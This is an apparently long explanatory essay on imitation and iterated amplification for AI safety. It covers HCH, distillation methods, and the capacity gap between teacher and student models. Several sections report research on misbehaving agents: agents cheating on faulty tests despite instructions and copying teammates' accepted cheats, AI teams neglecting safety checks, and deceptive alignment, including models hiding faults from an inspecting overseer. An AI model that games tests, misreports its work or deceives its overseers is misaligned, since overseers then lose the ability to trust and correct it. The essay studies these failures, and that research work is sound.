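Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. When they worked in teams and a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of those who saw it cheated too. These figures are for one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This difference between the models fits Hubinger's view that a group's safety depends heavily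 on its members.

HCH has no shared record and no automatic check that marks answers as accepted. Each human sees only a question and the replies to their own subquestions. Vaid's largest experiment is somewhat closer to this. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any label. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Seeing code that worked was evidently enough to lead many of them to cheat, without a clever argument. A human in HCH might likewise build on a subanswer that cuts corners.

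Agents cheated less after a fresh start. Those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 per cent of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents who hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. HCH gives every human a fresh start on every question, so bad habits should not persist easily. Review helped less. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated.

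The other study was about neglect, as in the story of the hospital buses. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager split it into eight parts for eight coders who couldn't message one another. The setup with a manager looks a lot like one human in HCH with eight subquestions.

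With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's performance on one task, or when working alone, was therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies would perform.

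Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average advantage of a single agent fell from 24 points to 4. The link was much weaker on the news task. Also, a language model identified the behaviours from transcripts after being told how each run had ended, which could have biased its judgement.

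Reviews and group chats didn't reliably close the gap. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone worked best. HCH already has part of this remedy, because the human who splits a question also writes its answer, whereas the manager in the experiment wrote no code. That human could also use one subquestion to ask whether the complete plan would hurt anyone, but they have to think of asking, and they will know only what is in the replies.

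Both studies used language models rather than people, so they are weak evidence about the ideal tree. They are better evidence about trees that developers could build, which would consist of models trained to act like people. In those trees too, good behaviour in a single copy is not enough to make the whole tree safe.

### Small errors in many copies

Yudkowsky admired the idea of exact imitation because it avoids a problem with all training that rewards only the visible result. Developers can easily test whether a program solves Rubik's cubes, but not whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would produce work with only the properties that the person's own work would have.

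An inexact copy of a human may not be safe, and Yudkowsky thought its safety depends entirely on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano that is exactly like him but five IQ points duller would still be fairly safe, whereas a copy that merely passes for human in conversation offers no protection against anything the human judging it can't detect. Errors also build up over rounds of training. The second model learns from humans whose assistants are already imperfect copies, so it picks up those copies' errors and adds its own.

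Even rare errors could make the tree unsafe. Yudkowsky imagined a tree that sends a quadrillion messages, where an attacker could do harm by corrupting a billion of them. A bad copy of a human would then need to misbehave in only one message in a million. Testers could try to catch it by comparing its predictions with what real humans write, but each comparison lowers the odds that the copy is bad rather than honest by only about one part in a million. After a million comparisons, those odds are still 37 per cent of their starting value. Reducing them by a factor of a thousand takes about seven million comparisons, each requiring a day of human work. Christiano thought that better mathematics could cut the number to a handful for each bad copy, under plausible assumptions.

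Christiano agreed with his critic's main point. He didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and wasn't relying on it. He expected imperfect copies to make many mistakes, and wanted to ensure that these came from being less clever and never from pursuing something harmful. That required an overseer smarter than the model, who could see enough of the model's thinking to spot harmful side effects, and a way to find the situations in which the model was most likely to behave badly. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

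### A good copy with a different goal

Hubinger was just as worried about trained imitators. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, he said that if developers know only that a model trained to imitate someone seems to behave similarly, it is clearly not safe to amplify and probably not safe to train at all. Such a model has most likely learned some goal of its own that happens to produce similar behaviour. In the worst case, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*, the model imitates well during training because it expects this to let it pursue its own goal later.

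Hubinger proposed that the amplified system, Amp(M), should inspect its own model, M. Each time the developers update the team that M is learning to imitate, Amp(M) examines M with tools that show its internal workings and with inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Amp(M) is then always at least as strong as any team M has learned from. M could still become stronger than those teams if it found a much more efficient way to do what they do, and even a weaker model might hide its intentions if hiding them is easier than detecting them. The inspections also have to be frequent enough to catch deception as it begins, because a model that is already deceptive may start hiding the evidence.

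Checking that the model M is myopic may be easier than looking for deception directly. A myopic imitator would choose its answer only by a fixed standard, such as how close the answer is to what HCH (the tree of imitated humans) would say. Deceptive alignment requires a model to care about later consequences, so a myopic model can't be deceptive in that way. Nobody yet has a dependable way to check for myopia.

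A stricter version makes the inspection part of training. M is scored both on imitation and on Amp(M)'s estimate of how likely M is to cause a catastrophe. This discourages dangerous behaviour before it develops, but M can also improve its score by hiding a fault from Amp(M), which is an incentive that imitation was supposed to remove.

### The argument that imitators are probably safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think fears of this kind are mistaken. They mainly argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took over and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate humans well. They say anyone who claims otherwise needs to justify every step of the story,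 and they answer six such stories.

The first argument against expecting deceptive alignment is that the deceiver would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training change its parameters, and that its later outputs will affect the world. A planning routine inside an imitator doesn't need these beliefs. It only has to help predict a human action, and for that it can treat the world as ending when the calculation ends. It also gets no evidence of the network changing anything outside.

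Their other objection is that training would gradually remove the deceiver. To imitate well, the network must contain some part that predicts what a human would do. During training, the deceiver only passes on that part's answer, which Cohen and Hutter point out is a trivial task. Training would tend to replace the deceiver with something that always passes the answer on, and put its parameters to better use. If the two parts share parameters, the deceiver should fade, just as a network trained on both pictures and music forgets the music once it is trained only on pictures. Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on how future networks are built.

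They also answer a stranger worry of Christiano's, about *malign predictors*. A powerful predictor considers many explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings in some simulated universe are broadcasting it, hoping that such a predictor will rely on them. The beings would broadcast accurate human behaviour for a long time and then make a deliberate, well-timed error that serves their interests. Christiano thought this was possible, not that it was likely.

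Cohen and Hutter reply by comparing how much information each explanation needs. The beings would have to choose our world from a range of important worlds that outsiders could exploit. The predictor could use that same range directly and leave out the beings. If describing the beings takes an extra 50 bits, a predictor that favours simple explanations gives the version with the beings about a quadrillionth of the weight. Cohen and Hutter add that if that version were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

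A third reply answers the argument in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a model might learn to plan optimally because optimal planning is simpler to describe than human planning. Cohen and Hutter find it odd that an AI could be clever enough to take over the world but unable to tell a human's plans from optimal ones, when its training data are full of plainly imperfect plans.

### When the model imitates an amplified system

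After enough rounds of amplification, the team that M imitates can do things that no human can. Cohen and Hutter's main argument doesn't cover that case, because it relies on the historical fact that no human has taken control of humanity, and there is no such history for a tree of 88,573 humans. Repairing the argument would require showing that the tree would never take control either, which brings back every objection to HCH. The argument is strongest in the early rounds, when the helpers are weak and the team behaves much like one person with a good notebook.

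The reply about optimal planning weakens for the same reason. As the team improves, its plans get closer to the best possible ones, so the training data contain less evidence to distinguish the two.

Amplification also undermines part of the reply on deceptive alignment. An ordinary imitator never observes its own effects on the world. In amplification, the overseer reads M's answers and uses them to write the next training examples, so M learns from data that its own earlier answers helped to shape. Representing how its answers influence people could help M predict that data. The argument that training gradually removes the deceiver doesn't depend on who is being imitated, so it still applies, with its original caveats. Most of the reply on malign predictors also still applies.

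*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It rates an AI's ability to exploit the helper systems that train or check it as medium for plain imitation and high for imitative amplification. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is also limited to human extinction. A tree of faithful imitators could avoid causing extinction and still produce a sepsis program that sends sick patients home.

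## What happens when the model cannot copy its amplified teacher?

Christiano abandoned pure imitation mainly because the model M must eventually fail at it. Each round gives the overseer better helpers, so the teacher gets stronger while M stays the same size. If every human asks three subquestions, M has to match 13 humans in a single call after three rounds, and 29,524 after ten. No network of fixed size can keep matching the teacher, however well the training goes. Using a bigger network doesn't solve the problem, because the overseer then consults copies of the bigger network.

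Researchers call the difference in ability between a teacher model and its student the *capacity gap*. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes it as a recurring problem in ordinary machine learning, where a student can get worse by learning from a very capable teacher. One remedy is to put a teacher of intermediate ability between the two. Amplification already does something similar, because each teacher is only one level of humans above the model it trains. This makes each step smaller, but M still has to take more and more of them.

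Hubinger's case for imitation is about what a perfect copy would do. If M can't copy its amplified teacher perfectly, its safety depends on which imperfect copy training produces.

### A robot that can only stack blocks slowly

Christiano's *Against mimicry* illustrates the problem using a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human stacks the blocks in about three seconds in 95 per cent of trials, but in the other 5 per cent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce the human's failure almost exactly.

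We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the human never does that. Suppose the robot fails in a fraction q of its trials and stacks slowly in the rest. We can then calculate which q makes the robot the closest copy of the human.

One simple measure is the chance that the human and the robot do the same thing when each tries once. They match only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × q, where q is the robot's chance of failing. This probability is highest, at 5 per cent, when the robot always fails.

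A more common measure in machine learning is the *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions. For the robot and the human it is:

KL(robot‖human) = the sum, over all behaviours x, of robot(x) × ln( robot(x) / human(x) )

If the robot always fails, the sum has only one nonzero term, and the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the robot ever stacks slowly, even once in a million trials, the divergence is infinite, because the sum then divides by the human's probability of stacking slowly, which is zero. The robot therefore gets the best possible score by always failing.

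Swapping the two distributions gives KL(human‖robot), which averages over what the human does. It is infinite for every q, because the human usually stacks fast and the robot never can. Apart from a constant, this is the usual loss for imitative amplification, so here that loss is the same for a useful robot as for a useless one.

A third measure, *total variation distance*, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Here it is ½ × (0.95 + (1 − q) + |q − 0.05|), which equals 0.95 whenever the failure rate q is 5 per cent or more.

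| How often the robot fails | Chance of matching the human | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 5% | 3.0 | infinite | 0.95 |
| half the time | 2.5% | infinite | infinite | 0.95 |
| 5% of the time | 0.25% | infinite | infinite | 0.95 |
| never | 0% | infinite | infinite | 1.00 |

Depending on the measure, the best copy is a robot that always fails, any robot that fails at least as often as the human, or any robot at all. No measure in the table favours the robot that never fails. Two of them rank it alone in last place, and the two KL divergences give it an infinite score, the worst possible.

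Minimising either divergence favours failure even when the divergences are finite. If the human stacked slowly once in a million trials, the robot with the lowest KL(robot‖human) would fail 99.998 per cent of the time. If instead the robot managed to stack fast once in a million trials, KL(human‖robot) would be about 12.9 for a robot that failed in all other trials and 13.1 for one that failed as often as the human, so the robot that almost always fails would again have the lower divergence.

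A better measure would count a slow success as nearly the same as a fast one. Developers could easily do this for blocks by giving the robot a small penalty for each extra second and a large one for a collapse. It is much harder for written answers, because two transit plans can differ by one word and recommend opposite things, or share hardly a sentence and give the same advice.

Christiano concluded from this that a system that can't copy its user exactly isn't guaranteed to do only what the user would do. We wouldn't want that guarantee, because the robot's most useful behaviour is one the human never shows. The system's behaviour depends on how it approximates what it can't copy. A robot that drops blocks is harmless, but a model that can't reproduce a whole transit plan might keep the confident recommendation and omit the warning about a risk.

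### Answers that are harder to copy than to produce

M can also fall short because a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and predicting the next piece of someone else's answer can be harder than writing a complete answer of its own. Christiano argued that exactly imitating an expert is generally much harder than solving the expert's task.

For example, suppose the question asks for a number that is the product of two primes. The overseer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97". To imitate this from left to right, M has to predict 89 after seeing only 8,633, so it has to factor 8,633. The overseer never factored anything, and M could have answered correctly with "15 = 3 × 5". A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long in a fraction of a second, but much of the internet's encryption has relied on the difficulty of reversing that multiplication.

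Christiano concluded that imitating long answers requires either a better method or some reinforcement learning. He also saw little to gain from avoiding reinforcement learning, because he thought any safe version of the scheme would need an overseer who could evaluate M's work properly. Critics who consider imitation safer dispute this requirement, because they think the overseer doesn't need defences as strong when M only copies the overseer's answers as when M is rewarded for finding the overseer's mistakes.

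### Teachers who make themselves easier to copy

One remedy is for the teacher to do the task in a way that the student can copy. This would solve the block-stacking problem. If the human slows down to ten seconds, both human and robot can stack slowly 95 per cent of the time and fail the other 5 per cent, so the robot gets a perfect score on every measure of distance.

But the overseer has to know what is easy for M, and an answer that seems simple to a person can be hard for a model. *Didactic to Constructive* (2026) gives a reason models do badly when they directly copy experts' solutions to hard problems. Experts write for human readers, so they leave out small steps that a reader can fill in but a model needs. They also leave out the false starts and corrections that some reasoning models rely on. In this case, a solution that is easier for the model to copy would be longer and messier.

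Researchers have begun to automate this kind of teaching. The method in *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) first identifies gaps in the student model's knowledge. It then puts the missing material in order and rewrites it to suit the student's capacity. The student must nearly match the teacher on the basics before it moves on.

Simplifying the overseer's answers so that M can copy them also does more harm with each round of amplification. The overseer is supposed to give better answers than M could produce alone. If every answer has to be within M's abilities, the answers will stop improving when M does.

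### Meeting halfway

Christiano worked out a more systematic version, which Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes as a three-player game. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI learning the task, and Eva is a second AI that acts as an evaluator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva guesses who made each attempt.

Hugh must always complete the task, but within that limit he tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass for Hugh. In the block example, Eva would soon learn that a three-second stack comes from Hugh, so Hugh would slow down. Arthur couldn't pass for Hugh by failing, because Hugh never fails and Eva can recognise a collapsed pile. Arthur's best option is to stack the blocks in ten seconds, which is what we wanted.

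The scheme builds on *generative adversarial networks*, in which one network produces imitations of real data and another tries to spot them. Here, the source of the real data also cooperates. Only Hugh tries to maximise results in the outside world, and his choices determine how the task gets done. Hugh would hardly ever take a catastrophic action, so if Eva can recognise one, she will guess that it came from Arthur. This gives Arthur a reason to avoid such actions.

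The method can teach Arthur only what lies in the intersection of his abilities and Hugh's, which can exclude tasks that both can do. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can cross a room, but the intersection of their abilities includes no way of moving. More exactly, the method fails if Eva can sort all the ways of doing the task into two groups, such that each player can use only the ways in his own group.

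To get beyond the intersection, Hugh would need help from earlier AI systems, as in amplification. Arbital expresses more uncertainty about how often this would work than for approval-directed systems. Hugh also has to understand Eva well enough to know how she tells him apart from Arthur, which could take detailed feedback, a transparent model or more AI assistants. Eva and Arthur also have to stay roughly equal in skill, as experience with adversarial networks had already shown.

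Once in use, Arthur would normally choose an action and carry it out without Hugh. Occasionally, the system would pause before the action, and Hugh would produce his own version without seeing Arthur's. Arthur scores 1 if Eva can't tell the two versions apart and −1 if she can. This removes one weakness of having an overseer rate closeness, because Arthur can't talk Hugh into a different standard. Eva still examines Arthur's work, so Arthur could gain by exploiting her blind spots, just as a model trained for approval could exploit the overseer's.

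### Inferring what the human was trying to do

Another way to deal with the slow robot is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring the goal behind the human's behaviour and having the robot pursue it. A robot that inferred "stack the blocks" from the human's trials would count a ten-second stack as a success.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the three-player game with an early method of this kind, published by Abbeel and Ng in 2004. Their algorithm looks for a reward function that separates the expert's behaviour from every strategy the AI has tried. The AI then learns a new strategy that scores well on that reward function, and the two steps repeat. The reward function serves the same purpose as Eva, which is to recognise the human, and it need not match what the human cares about.

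This can go wrong when the AI can't do everything the expert can. Suppose an expert at a video game sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. The algorithm may then reward collecting stars, because that identifies the player as human. The AI keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the expert's score by other means. In Christiano's version, the expert would inspect the reward function, stop collecting stars, and let the algorithm look for a different reward function. This is harder when the expert and the AI move through the game in completely different ways, but the expert could then steer an AI-controlled character with simple instructions about where to go.

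Abbeel and Ng's method is still a form of imitation. It never does better than the expert, and it copies every quirk of the expert's behaviour that the reward function can measure. Developers could instead treat the inferred reward as the human's actual goal and let the AI pursue it by any means. The AI could then find high-scoring actions that no human would take.

A less pessimistic view of the capacity gap also appears on Arbital. Researchers who train imitators already meet their systems halfway, though they don't use that term, by choosing tasks the systems can manage and methods they can copy. Christiano didn't expect the problem to become radically harder as AI systems improve.

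### Correcting the student on its own attempts

The remaining remedy is to let M produce its own answers and use reinforcement learning to reward the ones closest to the teacher's. If a human judges the closeness, M can earn a higher score by influencing the judge. A formula can score the answers instead when the teacher is a language model. This method, called *on-policy distillation*, became a standard way to train language models in 2025 and 2026.

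Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Ordinary reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only whether you won. Copying a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. The student can make an early mistake that the teacher never makes, and then not know how to continue. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades each of your own moves.

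Training proceeds as follows.

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads along and, for each *token* (a word or part of a word), gives the probability that it would have written the same one.
3. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The student's parameters shift to make tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.

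If the student gives a token a probability of 0.25 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.7. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher only 0.001, the reward is about −6.2. In Thinking Machines Lab's version, each token gets credit only for its own reward, not for later ones, so the training is myopic in the same sense as approval-based amplification, but one token at a time.

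On-policy distillation is effective and takes little computing time. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, one of which scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of American mathematics competition problems, after copying a teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning on correct answers then raised its score to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 hours of processor time. Using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours.

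This approach is attractive for amplification because M would practise on answers it can give while still aiming to match the overseer. But a human overseer can't state the probability of every token in M's answer, so the developers would need a model that predicts the overseer, like the one Christiano and colleagues trained in 2018. Any errors in that model would affect the scores.

### A student that forgot how to stop

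On-policy distillation rewards the student for minimising KL(student‖teacher), the same measure under which the best robot always drops the blocks. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues call this measure *mode-seeking* because it favours settling on a few of the teacher's likely answers over covering them all. They found that using it made students' answers less varied and gave unstable feedback where the teacher was unsure what to write next.

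*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a case close to the block-stacking problem. The researchers trained a small Qwen model with a larger one as the teacher, and the two models used different special markers to end an answer. The teacher gave the student's marker a very low probability, so training made the student stop using it. The student almost never produced the teacher's marker, so it had almost no chance to earn a reward for it and didn't learn to use it. As a result, its answers grew longer and more repetitive.

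The student's closeness score stayed high throughout. The teacher rates each token based on everything the student has already written, and a language model that reads repetitive text tends to continue the repetition. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by having the teacher continue the student's answers. The teacher rarely repeated itself when it started from the original question, but did so more often when it took over near the point where the student had begun to loop. They call this *spurious agreement*.

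Thinking Machines Lab had called this kind of reward "unhackable", because a good score always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. That is true of each token given the text before it, but the student writes that text. The teacher's standard drifted with the student's output, without any intent to deceive, much as an overseer may adjust their idea of what counts as close after reading M's answer.

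The collapse disappeared when Zhang and colleagues gave both models the same marker or left the markers out of the training. They also point out that a mismatch causes collapse only when it involves a token that the answer requires, that the teacher would almost always produce, and that the student can't. For milder mismatches, they switched to KL(teacher‖student) wherever the student gave too little probability to the tokens the teacher preferred. This raised average accuracy on competition mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points over the standard method.

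Other experiments show that a stronger teacher is not always a better one. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with two teachers. One was the model as it was before that improvement, and the other was a larger related model that scored slightly higher than the student. Both teachers returned the student to about its old level. They concluded that the student picks up the teacher's way of thinking, whatever the teacher's score. If the two ways of thinking differ too much, the student may not learn effectively, although copying some of the teacher's answers first can help. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reports runs that stalled while the student was still far from matching its teacher.

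### Copying a teacher who has seen the solution

In most of these experiments the teacher is a different model, whereas in amplification it is M itself with extra help. *Self-distillation* is closer to amplification, because the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given useful information, such as a worked solution. The student must learn to give the same answers without that information.

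Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation can seriously damage a model's reasoning. They chose 100 mathematics problems that a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model solved only some of the time. Without help, the model got 30 per cent right. Its answers averaged about 13,000 tokens and contained 183 expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". When shown the full solution, it got 98 per cent right in about 1,900 tokens, with only 9 expressions of doubt.

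They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other and tested it without any help.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| correct answers written without help | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 65.5 |

Training on the better-informed teacher's answers cut the AIME score by more than half, even though every answer was correct. The model had learned to write as if it already knew the solution, and had lost the habit of doubting and checking that it needed when it did not know. On-policy training, in which the teacher corrects the model's own attempts, still lowered the score by about 40 per cent when the teacher could see the full solution, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues penalised expressions of doubt during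 ordinary reinforcement learning. The score fell again, though by less, which suggests that the loss of doubt was part of the cause.

The drop was larger when they updated the teacher along with the student, even when they did so slowly. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, which made the student more confident still. Amplification has the same loop because the developers rebuild the overseer's team from the improved M in every round. It also hides the checking in a similar way. In the derivative problem, M sees the question and the 9, but not the steps that justified it.

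Self-distillation works in some settings. On chemistry questions of only six types, models trained with it learned faster and gave shorter answers than models trained with reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues think doubt matters less when a model keeps meeting the same kinds of problem. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on programming problems that the models hadn't been trained on. Self-distillation lowered their scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while reinforcement learning raised them by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. These results are more relevant to amplification than the chemistry results, because amplification is meant for new and difficult questions.

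Part of the trouble is that the teacher acts on information the student doesn't have. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews research on this *imitation gap*, a problem already known in robotics. Imagine a teacher who knows which of two doors is right and always walks through it. A student who can't tell the doors apart sees the teacher use each door half the time, and learns to pick one at random. The student would do better to look through the keyhole first, but the teacher never needs to look, so never demonstrates it. A well-informed teacher isn't necessarily a good critic either. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), teachers with the solution could recover from a student's mistakes but didn't reliably recognise them.

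The comparison with amplification isn't exact, because a worked solution may contain ideas the student could never have found, whereas the overseer's helpers are copies of M. Given enough time, M could in principle work through the same subquestions and reach the same answers. Developers could also train M on the team's working as well as its conclusion, which would preserve the doubts and checks. But M would then have to write all of that out each time, and would lose much of the speed that distillation is supposed to provide.

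### Copying the improvement instead of the teacher

A July 2026 result suggests separating what a teacher has learned from what it can do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a small teacher whose score on AIME 2024 reinforcement learning had raised to 51.3 per cent. The student, a larger model, already scored 56.7 per cent, but it fell to about 50 per cent when it simply imitated the teacher.

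They then compared the teacher with its earlier version to measure how much more or less likely reinforcement learning had made each token. They used this change as the student's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where the student started. The student's score rose to 63.1. The comparison cancels out much of the effect of the small model's limitations and leaves what its training had encouraged. In effect, Feng and colleagues inferred a reward as Abbeel and Ng did, but from a change in the teacher's behaviour rather than from the behaviour itself.

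The student ended up performing well above its teacher, which an imitator can't be expected to do. It did this by maximising a reward, so we can no longer trust it, as we might an imitator, to do only what its teacher would do.

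## Which problems force an imitating system to search for approved answers?

Even a model that copies its overseer perfectly will maximise approval if the overseer's own method is to generate many candidate answers and keep whichever looks best. Wei Dai suspected that the overseer can solve some problems, such as breaking a cipher, only this way.

Suppose the overseer must design a strong encryption system, and one subtask is to try to break a candidate design. In imitative amplification, the overseer has to know how to split the attack into subquestions. Dai argued that this seems to require an expert codebreaker, and that even an expert would be limited to known kinds of attack. With approval-based amplification or debate, the overseer only has to recognise an attack that works, which is far easier because anyone can run the attack on an encrypted message and see whether the original text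 comes out.

Christiano replied that the overseer doesn't need to be an expert, because an imitating system can copy reinforcement learning. The overseer splits "solve X" into four steps:

1. Ask a copy of M to solve X.
2. Ask a second copy of M to solve X.
3. Generate a random candidate solution.
4. Evaluate all three and give the best one as the answer.

M then learns to give the answer that won. Christiano thought this would take roughly as much computation as reinforcement learning and be dangerous in the same way. He wanted a different decomposition that solves the problem without the dangerous kind of optimisation, and he didn't think finding one would require an expert codebreaker.

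### Twenty rounds of guessing

Suppose a random guess solves X with probability e, and M can't solve it at all before training. In the first round, only the guess can succeed, so M learns to fail with probability 1 − e. In the second round, the overseer has two copies of this M and a new guess, and all three fail with probability (1 − e)³. In the third round, the probability is (1 − e)⁷. After n rounds, M fails with probability

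(1 − e)^(2ⁿ − 1)

If e is one in a million, M succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time after ten rounds, 65 per cent after 20 and 98 per cent after 22. Each round roughly doubles the number of guesses behind M's answer, although the overseer compares only three candidates each time.

The calculation assumes that M reproduces the overseer's success rate exactly, however small it is, and so leaves out most of the difficulty of training M. After the first round, M has to learn to give the right answer one time in a million. The developers would need to collect about a million of the overseer's answers to expect even one right answer among them. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because M would need about a million attempts to get its first reward.

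A modern cipher would take too many guesses to break either way, because a 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. In theory, 128 rounds would give M a 63 per cent chance of finding the right one, but no training set could contain enough guesses to start the process.

### When a wrong answer beats the right one

So far, the evaluator has made no mistakes. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that one guess in ten million is a bad answer that the evaluator always prefers to a good one. In the cipher example, this could be a program that tampers with the test so that it reports a perfect attack. With N = 2ⁿ − 1 guesses and a probability b of finding the bad answer on each, a good answer wins with probability

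(1 − b)^N − (1 − e − b)^N

The first term is the chance that the search has found no bad answer, and the second is the chance that it has found no answer.

| Rounds | Guesses (millions) | Good answer wins | Bad answer wins | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.3 | 22% | 3% | 75% |
| 20 | 1.0 | 58% | 10% | 32% |
| 21 | 2.1 | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| 22 | 4.2 | 65% | 34% | 1% |
| 24 | 16.8 | 19% | 81% | 0% |

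Good answers are ten times as common as bad ones, so the search usually finds one first. But once it finds a bad answer, that answer replaces any good one and can't itself be replaced. The chance of a good result peaks near round 21 and then falls, even though M imitates the overseer perfectly in every round.

Programming tasks show a similar pattern. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied language models that make repeated attempts at a task, with human-written tests used to choose which solution to accept. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was finite and often very low. When the penalty for accepting a wrong solution was four times the reward for a right one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so further attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing solution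 was more likely to be wrong.

A formula in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows why hard problems are so vulnerable. If a model answers correctly with probability α, and a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction ε of wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

If a checker accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers, about 1 per cent of the answers it accepts will be wrong when the model is right half the time. When the model is right only one time in a hundred, about 50 per cent of the accepted answers will be wrong.

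Saunders hoped to avoid this by giving the overseer more computing power as the number of candidates grows. *NOVA* (2026) includes a simple model of such a trade-off, in which the rate of false positives falls as a power of the computing used for each check. Suppose doubling that computing halves the rate. To run the search for 24 rounds with the same total risk as 21, the overseer would have to check eight times as many candidates and use eight times as much computing on each, so checking would take 64 times as much computing in total.

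The extra effort also has to make the checker better. Asking the same checker repeatedly and taking a majority vote can make the results worse. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40 per cent of the candidates are right, and the checker accepts 90 per cent of those. It accepts 60 per cent of the wrong candidates three times in four, and the rest one time in twenty. A single check therefore accepts 47 per cent of the wrong candidates, while a majority vote over many checks accepts the 60 per cent that usually pass. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56 to 50 per cent.

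### Are the two variants really different?

Because imitation can copy a search, Saunders concluded that imitative and approval-based amplification can do the same tasks in much the same way, given unlimited computing. Saunders described both as ways of finding X*, the answer that the amplified overseer would rate highest. In the imitative version, the overseer searches through every possible answer, finds X*, and trains M to make it more probable. In the approval-based version, M produces answers and training makes each one more or less probable according to its rating. If training works perfectly, M gives X* in both cases.

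Dai questioned why an imitator would search for X* at all. For safety, the overseer might consider only a few candidates and give the best of those. A faithful imitator should reproduce that answer, even if X* would have scored higher. Rohin Shah agreed, and said that both of Saunders's schemes sounded like reinforcement learning. The supposedly imitative one combined random search with gradient updates, an algorithm that developers could use on any ordinary reward.

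Saunders explained that the comparison was about what an imitated human is free to do. The human may search through every possible output unless the instructions forbid it, which makes this behaviour "available in imitation by default". The developers would have to work out what a safe limited search looks like before they could forbid it. Saunders also translated in the other direction, by giving M a reward of 1 for doing what the overseer demonstrated and 0 for everything else. Reinforcement learning then trains M to imitate, so if the overseer demonstrated a safe search, M learns to give the result of that search.

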